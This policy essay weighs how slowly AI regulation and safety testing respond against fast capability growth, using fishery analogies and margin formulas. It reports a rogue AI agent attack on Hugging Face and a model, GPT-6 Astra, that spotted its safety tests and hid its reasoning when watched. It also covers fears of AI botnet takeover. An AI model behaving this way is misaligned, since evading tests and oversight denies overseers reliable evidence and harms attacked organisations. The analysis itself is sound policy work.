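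An agent that breaks into another organisation's computers without hurting anyone will usually fall outside this definition. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, calls that a mistake.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes events that could have caused harm but did not. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies have to include these "near misses" in a report only if they seem connected to a serious incident. The broader definition would give regulators earlier warning, just as a research survey can find a shortage of young fish before the catch falls. It would also send regulators many trivial reports, and sorting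 them can cause its own delay, as Services Australia's daily check of an inbox full of tip-offs and hoaxes shows.

Under these rules, reports go to offices in California, New York or the EU, and none of the rules requires the developer to tell the victim. New York's office is allowed but not required to pass reports to other government bodies. Even if the Medicare breach had qualified under all three sets of rules, Australia might not have learned of it any sooner.

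### From proposal to binding duty

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. From 2 August 2025 it imposed duties on companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission could not enforce these duties until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The EU took about 39 months to turn the proposal into law and another 24 to gain full enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

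California was much faster. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* records that SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025, passed the Senate on 28 May and the Assembly on 12 September, and was approved on 29 September. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047 lengthens the lag from about 12 months to about 23.

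According to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the New York bill was introduced on 5 March 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. The law requires developers to report incidents starting 1 January 2027.

| Rule | From | To | Months | Doublings at 4 months | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Introduction, January 2025 | Duty to report incidents, January 2026 | 12 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
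| New York RAISE Act | Introduction, March 2025 | Duty to report incidents, January 2027 | 22 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | Enforcement powers, August 2026 | 63 | 15.8 | 9.1 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Proposal, April 2021 | Duties apply, December 2027 | 79 | 19.8 | 11.3 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk products | Proposal, April 2021 | Duties apply, August 2028 | 87 | 21.8 | 12.5 |

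The 4-month column overstates capability growth in the EU case, because growth was slower before 2024. With a doubling time of 7 months through the end of 2023 and 4 months after that, capability doubles about 12 times between the proposal and the start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

Counting from the Commission's 2021 proposal is also misleading, because it contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament backed duties for the models behind systems such as ChatGPT in June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT came out. Enforcement followed about 38 months later, which is still enough time for more than nine doublings at 4 months each.

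Doublings are also a poor measure of whether a rule is out of date. A definition that depends on a number goes out of date faster than a duty to publish and follow a safety plan, which can apply to a model of any ability. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, the 10^26 threshold will not cover some of them.

### Loosening and tightening

So far, the EU has been faster to loosen its AI rules than to tighten them. Its duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review, and moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

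The postponement took about eight months to go from proposal to law, compared with 39 months for the Act. It came into force six days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, but the two events were largely unrelated. The postponed duties mostly concern how organisations use AI, and the dates for the rules on developers of the most powerful models did not change.

However, comparing an amendment with a whole new law is unfair, because an amendment settles fewer questions. The same amending law banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026, so these new restrictions became law as quickly as the postponement did.

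A postponement takes full effect on its first day, but companies and regulators need time to prepare for a new duty, which took about four months in this case. The fishery simulations by Brown and colleagues had a similar asymmetry, in which catches rose quickly but were cut slowly.

The AI safety bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The final version dropped the ban and moved the start from 90 days after the governor's signature, which would have been March 2026, to January 2027. That delay of more than nine months spans 2.4 doublings at the faster rate.

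The final version of New York's AI safety law created a state office, funded by developers, to enforce it. An earlier draft also required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. In 2026, Illinois passed the first US law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

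Pressure for stricter rules grew after the Hugging Face attack. By 24 August OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 September Wiener and the lawmakers behind the New York and Illinois acts asked AI companies to agree on a pace among themselves, because AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. Australia set up a taskforce when it announced the Medicare breach, and it plans an AI safety law for 2027.

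The quickest legal response relied on existing laws. Bonta sued OpenAI 128 days after the attack began, slightly longer than one 4-month doubling period. He based the case on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, so he did not need SB 53 to cover the attack. General laws like these have no rulemaking lag, but they leave companies unsure in advance what they have to do, and a court may take years to decide.

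The evidence on speed is therefore mixed. The EU's postponement moved through the legislature faster than the law it amended, but so did new restrictions that legislators attached to the same amendment. In the United States, New York weakened its bill before any of it took effect, while Illinois passed a stricter one. These are too few laws to establish a general pattern.

### The case for slow rulemaking

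Fast rulemaking also has drawbacks. If the EU had passed the Commission's proposal within a year, the AI Act would have had no specific rules for the models that now worry regulators most. The long negotiation gave legislators time to add those rules and avoid fixing early assumptions in law, which Carvão and colleagues warn against.

Slow rulemaking also leaves time for consultation. The text of SB 53 cites a report by the state's expert working group, testimony from legislative hearings and the safety plans that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily. Legislators could build on existing practice instead of guessing what companies could do. Consultation also makes a law more legitimate, since the people it affects have had a chance to object. Companies may be more willing to follow such a law, and a later government may find it harder to repeal.

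These benefits depend on how the extra time is used, and companies can also use it to lobby. MultiState recalls major industry campaigns against SB 1047. California's second attempt was narrower and missed the first well-known incident of the kind it was meant to address. The EU spent more than five years on its high-risk rules and still had to postpone them.

One way to keep the benefits of a slow process is to settle the principles slowly and the details quickly. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the two state laws differ on this. New York's new office can adopt regulations and consider further reporting requirements on its own authority. California officials can recommend new definitions, but the legislature has to pass another law to adopt them. SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature, longer than two doublings at 4 months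 each.

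## Arguments about learning by iteration when feedback is slow

Delays of this length matter if people discover mistakes too late to repair them. Most defenders of learning by iteration accept that testers and regulators lag behind AI developers, but argue that setting the rules before anyone has used the technology works worse.

### The case for iteration

The best-known version of the argument is in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is generally smarter than humans. Altman wanted to release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from each one. He argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes are still fairly low.

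Real use also reveals problems that developers may not foresee in a laboratory. In 2022 OpenAI reported that its staff had worried a great deal about people using GPT-3, its 2020 language model, for political disinformation, but had also had to stop people using it to write spam for dubious medical products. A company that had kept the model private and built defences only against propaganda would have missed much of the actual misuse.

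Keeping models private also makes the change larger when they are released. If a company improves its models in secret for three years at a doubling time of 7 months, the public faces a 35-fold jump on the day of release. If the company releases a model every six months, each jump is about 1.8-fold.

Altman wrote that OpenAI would change course significantly if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had been unusually cautious with GPT-2 in 2019 because it then expected AGI to arrive in one sudden jump. It now expected continuous progress, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. If progress is not continuous, the argument for iterative deployment is much weaker.

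In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that scientific understanding should guide AI policy and that policy should speed up the search for evidence. They propose that governments encourage testing before release, require developers to disclose more about safety, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. This is a stronger position than waiting to see what happens, because most of these measures would shorten the observation lag.

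### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The evidence dilemma resembles the Collingridge dilemma, but with much less time between the early and late stages.

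Some AI companies have already acted without conclusive data. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company can loosen such safeguards if later tests show they were unnecessary, so the downside of acting too early was fairly small.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect whatever is hard to study. They recall that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. They argue that the first goal of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and they list 15 ways to do so, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

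The two groups therefore agree on much of what governments should do first, and Bommasani and Casper both belong to the writing group for Bengio's report. The groups differ on how much evidence governments should require before going further. Bommasani's position is easier to defend when outsiders can see the evidence. If a company holds most of it, requiring more evidence lets that company influence when regulation begins.

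Anthropic's position changed in the way supporters of evidence-based policy would want. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company had mostly backed transparency laws, including California's SB 53, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the risks were too unclear for precise rules. In June 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview had shown how well a model could hack, Anthropic called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency with the power to block models. By then, SB 53 had been in force for only five months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

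### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the most severe objection to iteration in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argues that developers must succeed at alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims they intend, on the "first critical try". This is the first time anyone runs a system capable of killing everyone if its aims are wrong, so nobody would be left to correct a failure.

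Yudkowsky thinks people could probably solve alignment if they had unlimited retries. But they cannot safely train a system by letting it make lethal mistakes, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope the results carry over to dangerous ones. He expects some problems to appear only in the dangerous conditions. For example, a system too weak to deceive its developers gives them little information about whether a stronger one would.

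Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that there will be a first critical try, but argues that people can learn useful things before it by running experiments, building small models of alignment failures and studying what goes wrong in weaker systems. He concedes that nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they continue, and that nobody can be sure which small failures resemble the large one. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for scientists.

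The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was a small failure of the kind Christiano expected. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, treats it as a warning to the whole industry. He worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gives no calculation for that estimate. If he is right, people learned something important from the attack but had less than a year to act on it.

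Recent tests give some support to both Yudkowsky and Christiano. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that GPT-6 Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning after testers told it that someone was reading. These results suggest that good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, which is Yudkowsky's concern. Yet the testers noticed both problems without a catastrophe, as Christiano would expect. Their disagreement now depends partly on whether testers will still notice such behaviour when models are better at hiding it.

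### What a late correction can still do

People can sometimes repair a harm even when the correction comes late. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal went unreported for 84 days, yet the damage appears to have been minor and the agency could fix the weakness. For harms like this, a long lag increases the damage without making correction useless. Supporters of iteration need to show only that the damage stays limited and that somebody eventually finds it.

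A correction can also be based on conditions that have since changed. An article in Lawfare criticizes many state and federal bills for treating AI as a static technology, so their definitions may not cover the next generation of models. Lawmakers could keep correcting such laws and always be regulating last year's models, much as the 50 percent rule kept the cod quota above its falling target. Iteration works here only if lessons from one generation of models still apply to the next.

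Broad duties last longer than technical definitions, but only if someone enforces them. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) surveyed 29 European experts over two rounds in mid-2024. They broadly agreed that whether AI regulation stays useful will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical details. Only two respondents in one round and one in the other came from industry, so the panel may have given too little weight to how hard it is to comply with vague duties.

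The worst case for learning by iteration is a point of no return that comes before a clear signal. Critics of iteration have to show both that such a point exists and that no adequate warning will come in time. Long lags alone do not prove this, because a slow response can still succeed if the warning is early enough. In the simulated lake, the same warning left time to stop angling but came decades too late to restore the habitat. Supporters can therefore answer Yudkowsky by finding earlier warnings or preparing faster responses.

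### How large a margin developers need

A developer can set a trigger, a test result that obliges it to act, below the level it considers dangerous. Suppose it tests every T months, needs L months to respond, and capability doubles every D months. In the worst case, capability passes the trigger the day after a test. Nobody finds out for T months, and the response takes effect L months later. By then capability has grown by a factor of

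2^((T+L)/D)

The trigger must therefore be below the danger level by at least this factor. The table lists the factor for several testing intervals and response times.

| Months between tests (T) | Months to respond (L) | D = 7 months | D = 4 months | D = 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 4.4 | 13.5 | 32 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

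Suppose the danger begins with models that can complete 40-hour tasks. If tests are six months apart and responding takes three months, the trigger for responding has to be set at about 16 hours if time horizons double every 7 months, about 8 hours if they double every 4 months, and 5 hours if they double every 3 months.

The main weakness of this calculation is that nobody knows the danger level. If the true level is half the assumed one, the trigger is twice as high as it should be and the response comes one doubling time too late. A single number may not describe the danger, because a model's ability to hack and its tendency to do so without permission can change separately.

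The formula also works only if growth is smooth. If developers plan for a doubling time of 4 months and it drops to 2 months halfway through the nine months, capability grows about tenfold instead of 4.8-fold. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, the text of a talk, gives a reason to expect such a change. Abundant AI labour could speed up improvements to models after their main training, even without a massive increase in computing power for experiments.

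Measurement error can use up the whole margin. METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 5 to 40 hours, an eightfold range. To be safe, a developer would have to act when the top of the interval reaches the trigger. Froese and Pauly similarly want fishery managers to use the lower confidence limit when a stock estimate is doubtful. Acting this early would protect against error but cause more false alarms.

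### Anthropic's testing intervals

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. It also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements made without a new training run. The tests were meant to leave a safety margin by giving warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

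Effective compute could grow fourfold between tests, leaving a factor of 1.5 from that sixfold buffer for the response. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, Anthropic would have had about two months to respond. These factors refer to compute, so they are not directly comparable to the factors in the table, which could refer to time horizons.

Spacing the tests by compute rather than by date keeps the growth between tests the same when a developer scales up faster, because the tests come sooner. But responses to the results, such as securing a system or negotiating with a regulator, still take as many weeks as before.

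In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. With three months to respond, this change raises the necessary margin from 1.8 to 2.4 at a doubling time of 7 months, the long-run figure METR published in March 2025. At the current doubling time of 4 months, it raises the margin from 2.8 to 4.8.

The February 2026 version changed what happens after a trigger is crossed. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy relies instead on published safety goals and on risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop alone, less careful ones will set the pace. That may be true, but a margin protects people only if crossing the trigger leads to a response,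 and that response now depends on what competitors are doing.

An early test of the new policy came in November. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions and promises the company's own analysis of where it stands under the policy. The formal decision takes longer even when outsiders and insiders mostly agree on the facts.

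Anthropic's proposed federal law would use similar intervals. The Decoder reports that the law would require a risk report at least every six months and, at least once a year, a review of which developers it covers. If capability doubles every 4 months, it grows eightfold between yearly reviews.

### Faster loops

Embedded evaluators could shorten the testing interval the most. Amodei wants every leading AI company to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check training as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks. If the evaluators noticed every change immediately, T would fall to zero. With a three-month response and a four-month doubling time, the necessary margin would drop from 4.8 to 1.7.

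The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei arguing that companies can also arrange this faster than governments can pass a law, though he wants legislation too. Altman promised the same access at OpenAI within a day, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not fully kept the promise. He thinks they are right to let evaluators in, but says they withhold some access to protect their intellectual property. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, which began before the promise, had a similar problem because of the company's redactions. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but thinks publishing the details would have made the risk worse.

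Evaluators also cannot make a company act on what they find. Rodriguez says testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Faster testing would not have changed that outcome. Mowshowitz has the same worry about mandatory risk reports. He thinks a company could easily game them, and asks who would audit them and what would happen if a report was inadequate.

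Automation could make the tests faster. OpenAI has proposed tracking the perplexity of its base models, according to Mowshowitz. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve, and developers can compute it without paying people to attempt long tasks. But a model that predicts text better is not necessarily more dangerous, and perplexity does not directly measure what a model will do with tools. AI systems could also write new tests, but METR's staff got no useful designs from models. Kinniment and colleagues state in the title of their November update that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so faster tests may be less reliable.

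### Wider margins

If developers cannot respond faster, they can take precautions before they detect a problem. In the fishery simulations, a lower maximum catch protected the stock even when nobody noticed a decline. The nearest equivalent in AI is a safeguard that a company turns on before tests show danger, as one did in 2025 with protections against biological weapons.

A developer that needs nine months to detect and respond to a danger must act while the danger is still nine months of progress away, whatever the doubling time. If it kept its models at that level until its safeguards were ready, this margin could use up as much as nine months of its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are only 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and the leading American companies are closer than that to each other.

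Competition makes wide safety margins hard to keep. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Canada had the same problem with foreign boats that caught cod just outside its waters. A shared rule could solve this problem among the companies it covers, but they would first have to agree on a danger level that nobody can measure well.

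### Slower development

The remaining option is to slow the growth. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads it as a call to prepare ways to slow down in case people need them. He adds that before the Hugging Face attack he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, because the tools for doing so were poor and it was too early.

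Much of the dispute over the letter is about how fast AI would progress without intervention. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, points out that the letter's opponents want progress that is very fast by historical standards but not explosive. Most signatories would accept that speed and want to prevent a much faster one. If AI research does not accelerate sharply, the two groups would end up with similar policies.

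In his September essay, Amodei answers an old objection to slowing down, that nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes today's models can teach a great deal, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This argument supports iteration only if learning keeps up with AI progress. In the formula, lengthening the doubling time from 4 months to 7 halves the necessary margin, even if the tests stay the same.

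*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

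An upper limit on what such a wait could achieve can be calculated by assuming that a new generation of models takes 60 days, capability doubles every 4 months, and all research stops during the wait. The last column uses six months between tests and three months to respond.

| Wait per generation | Doubling time | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 4.8 |
| 14 days | 4.9 months | 3.5 |
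| 60 days | 8 months | 2.2 |
| 90 days | 10 months | 1.9 |

The real effect would be smaller, because researchers would continue to work with the previous model. Amodei claims only that the short wait is enough to keep a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

Some critics think his plan is too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI argues that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that scientists and regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so approving models one at a time could give unsafe companies a stamp of approval. Their objection also applies to the margin formula, which needs a known danger level. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced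 a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place. The ban would not need a finely adjusted trigger, but officials would still have to define superintelligence and detect anyone building it.

Others oppose any slowdown. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Romero also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The Indian Express lists Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, among the opponents. A delay would also postpone AI's benefits. Amodei himself expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and in his first essay he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years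 later.

ChinaTalk disputes the assumption that China would overtake a slower United States. Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, and without that help they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of 6 to 7. If American companies delayed the release of new models by another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of models to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or widen. Limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying releases does not slow growth inside the companies, so the option that best protects the American lead does less to reduce the danger Amodei describes.

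In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast transcript, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, which makes it hard to tell whether companies are keeping to an agreed pace. He still prefers pacing to a pause. The podcast also discusses whether product liability could be used instead. Liability may deter careless companies, and it can compensate people for harm that they survive and can prove in court, but it cannot correct irreversible harm.

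The companies' motives are open to question too. Maya Mikhailov of the software company Savvi AI argues in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers do not use the newest models, so developers would save money by training fewer of them. She also thinks a slowdown would invite rules that hurt cheaper rivals. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will back them. According to Common Dreams, he complained that the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft that would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block models. These doubts are good reasons to prefer binding rules to promises, but they do not show that AI is advancing at a safe rate.

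### Steps taken by December 2026

Anthropic has taken the most concrete steps. It moved the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and says no incident prompted the decision. The Straits Times reports that staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones. If the doubling time is 4 months, a six-week delay is about a third of a doubling.

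OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in the summer and later withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures. It has also announced some form of embedded evaluators. But it had released another frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December, so its pauses have delayed progress without stopping it.

The US government has let companies set the pace of AI progress. In September the White House and several leading companies signed a voluntary accord. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #188*, it allowed the companies to meet and agree on safety standards, and called on them to bring in embedded evaluators. The United States has also agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Congress has enacted neither Amodei's proposed speed limit nor the ban that Sanders and Casar want.

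### Differences from fisheries that change the answer

AI developers have far more control over their systems than fishery managers have over fish. They can read a model's internal records and switch the model off. This makes the lag L much shorter, unless the model is public or someone has stolen a copy. Canada could close the cod fishery, but cod continued to die of natural causes.

Fishery scientists understand how fish grow and breed, and they can use the many stocks that have already collapsed to estimate when another is in danger. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes from which to set a danger level. Biology also limits how fast fish can reproduce, but no similar limit is known on the speed of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

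AI might also speed up its own monitoring, which has no parallel in fisheries. If it shortened the testing interval, the response time and the doubling time by the same proportion, the necessary margin would not change. But suppose the doubling time falls from 4 months to 2 and the testing interval from 6 months to 3, while people still take 3 months to respond. The margin then rises from 4.8 to 8. Automated monitoring can keep up with automated research only if the decisions that follow get faster too. People would also still need time to check that the AI doing the monitoring was reliable.
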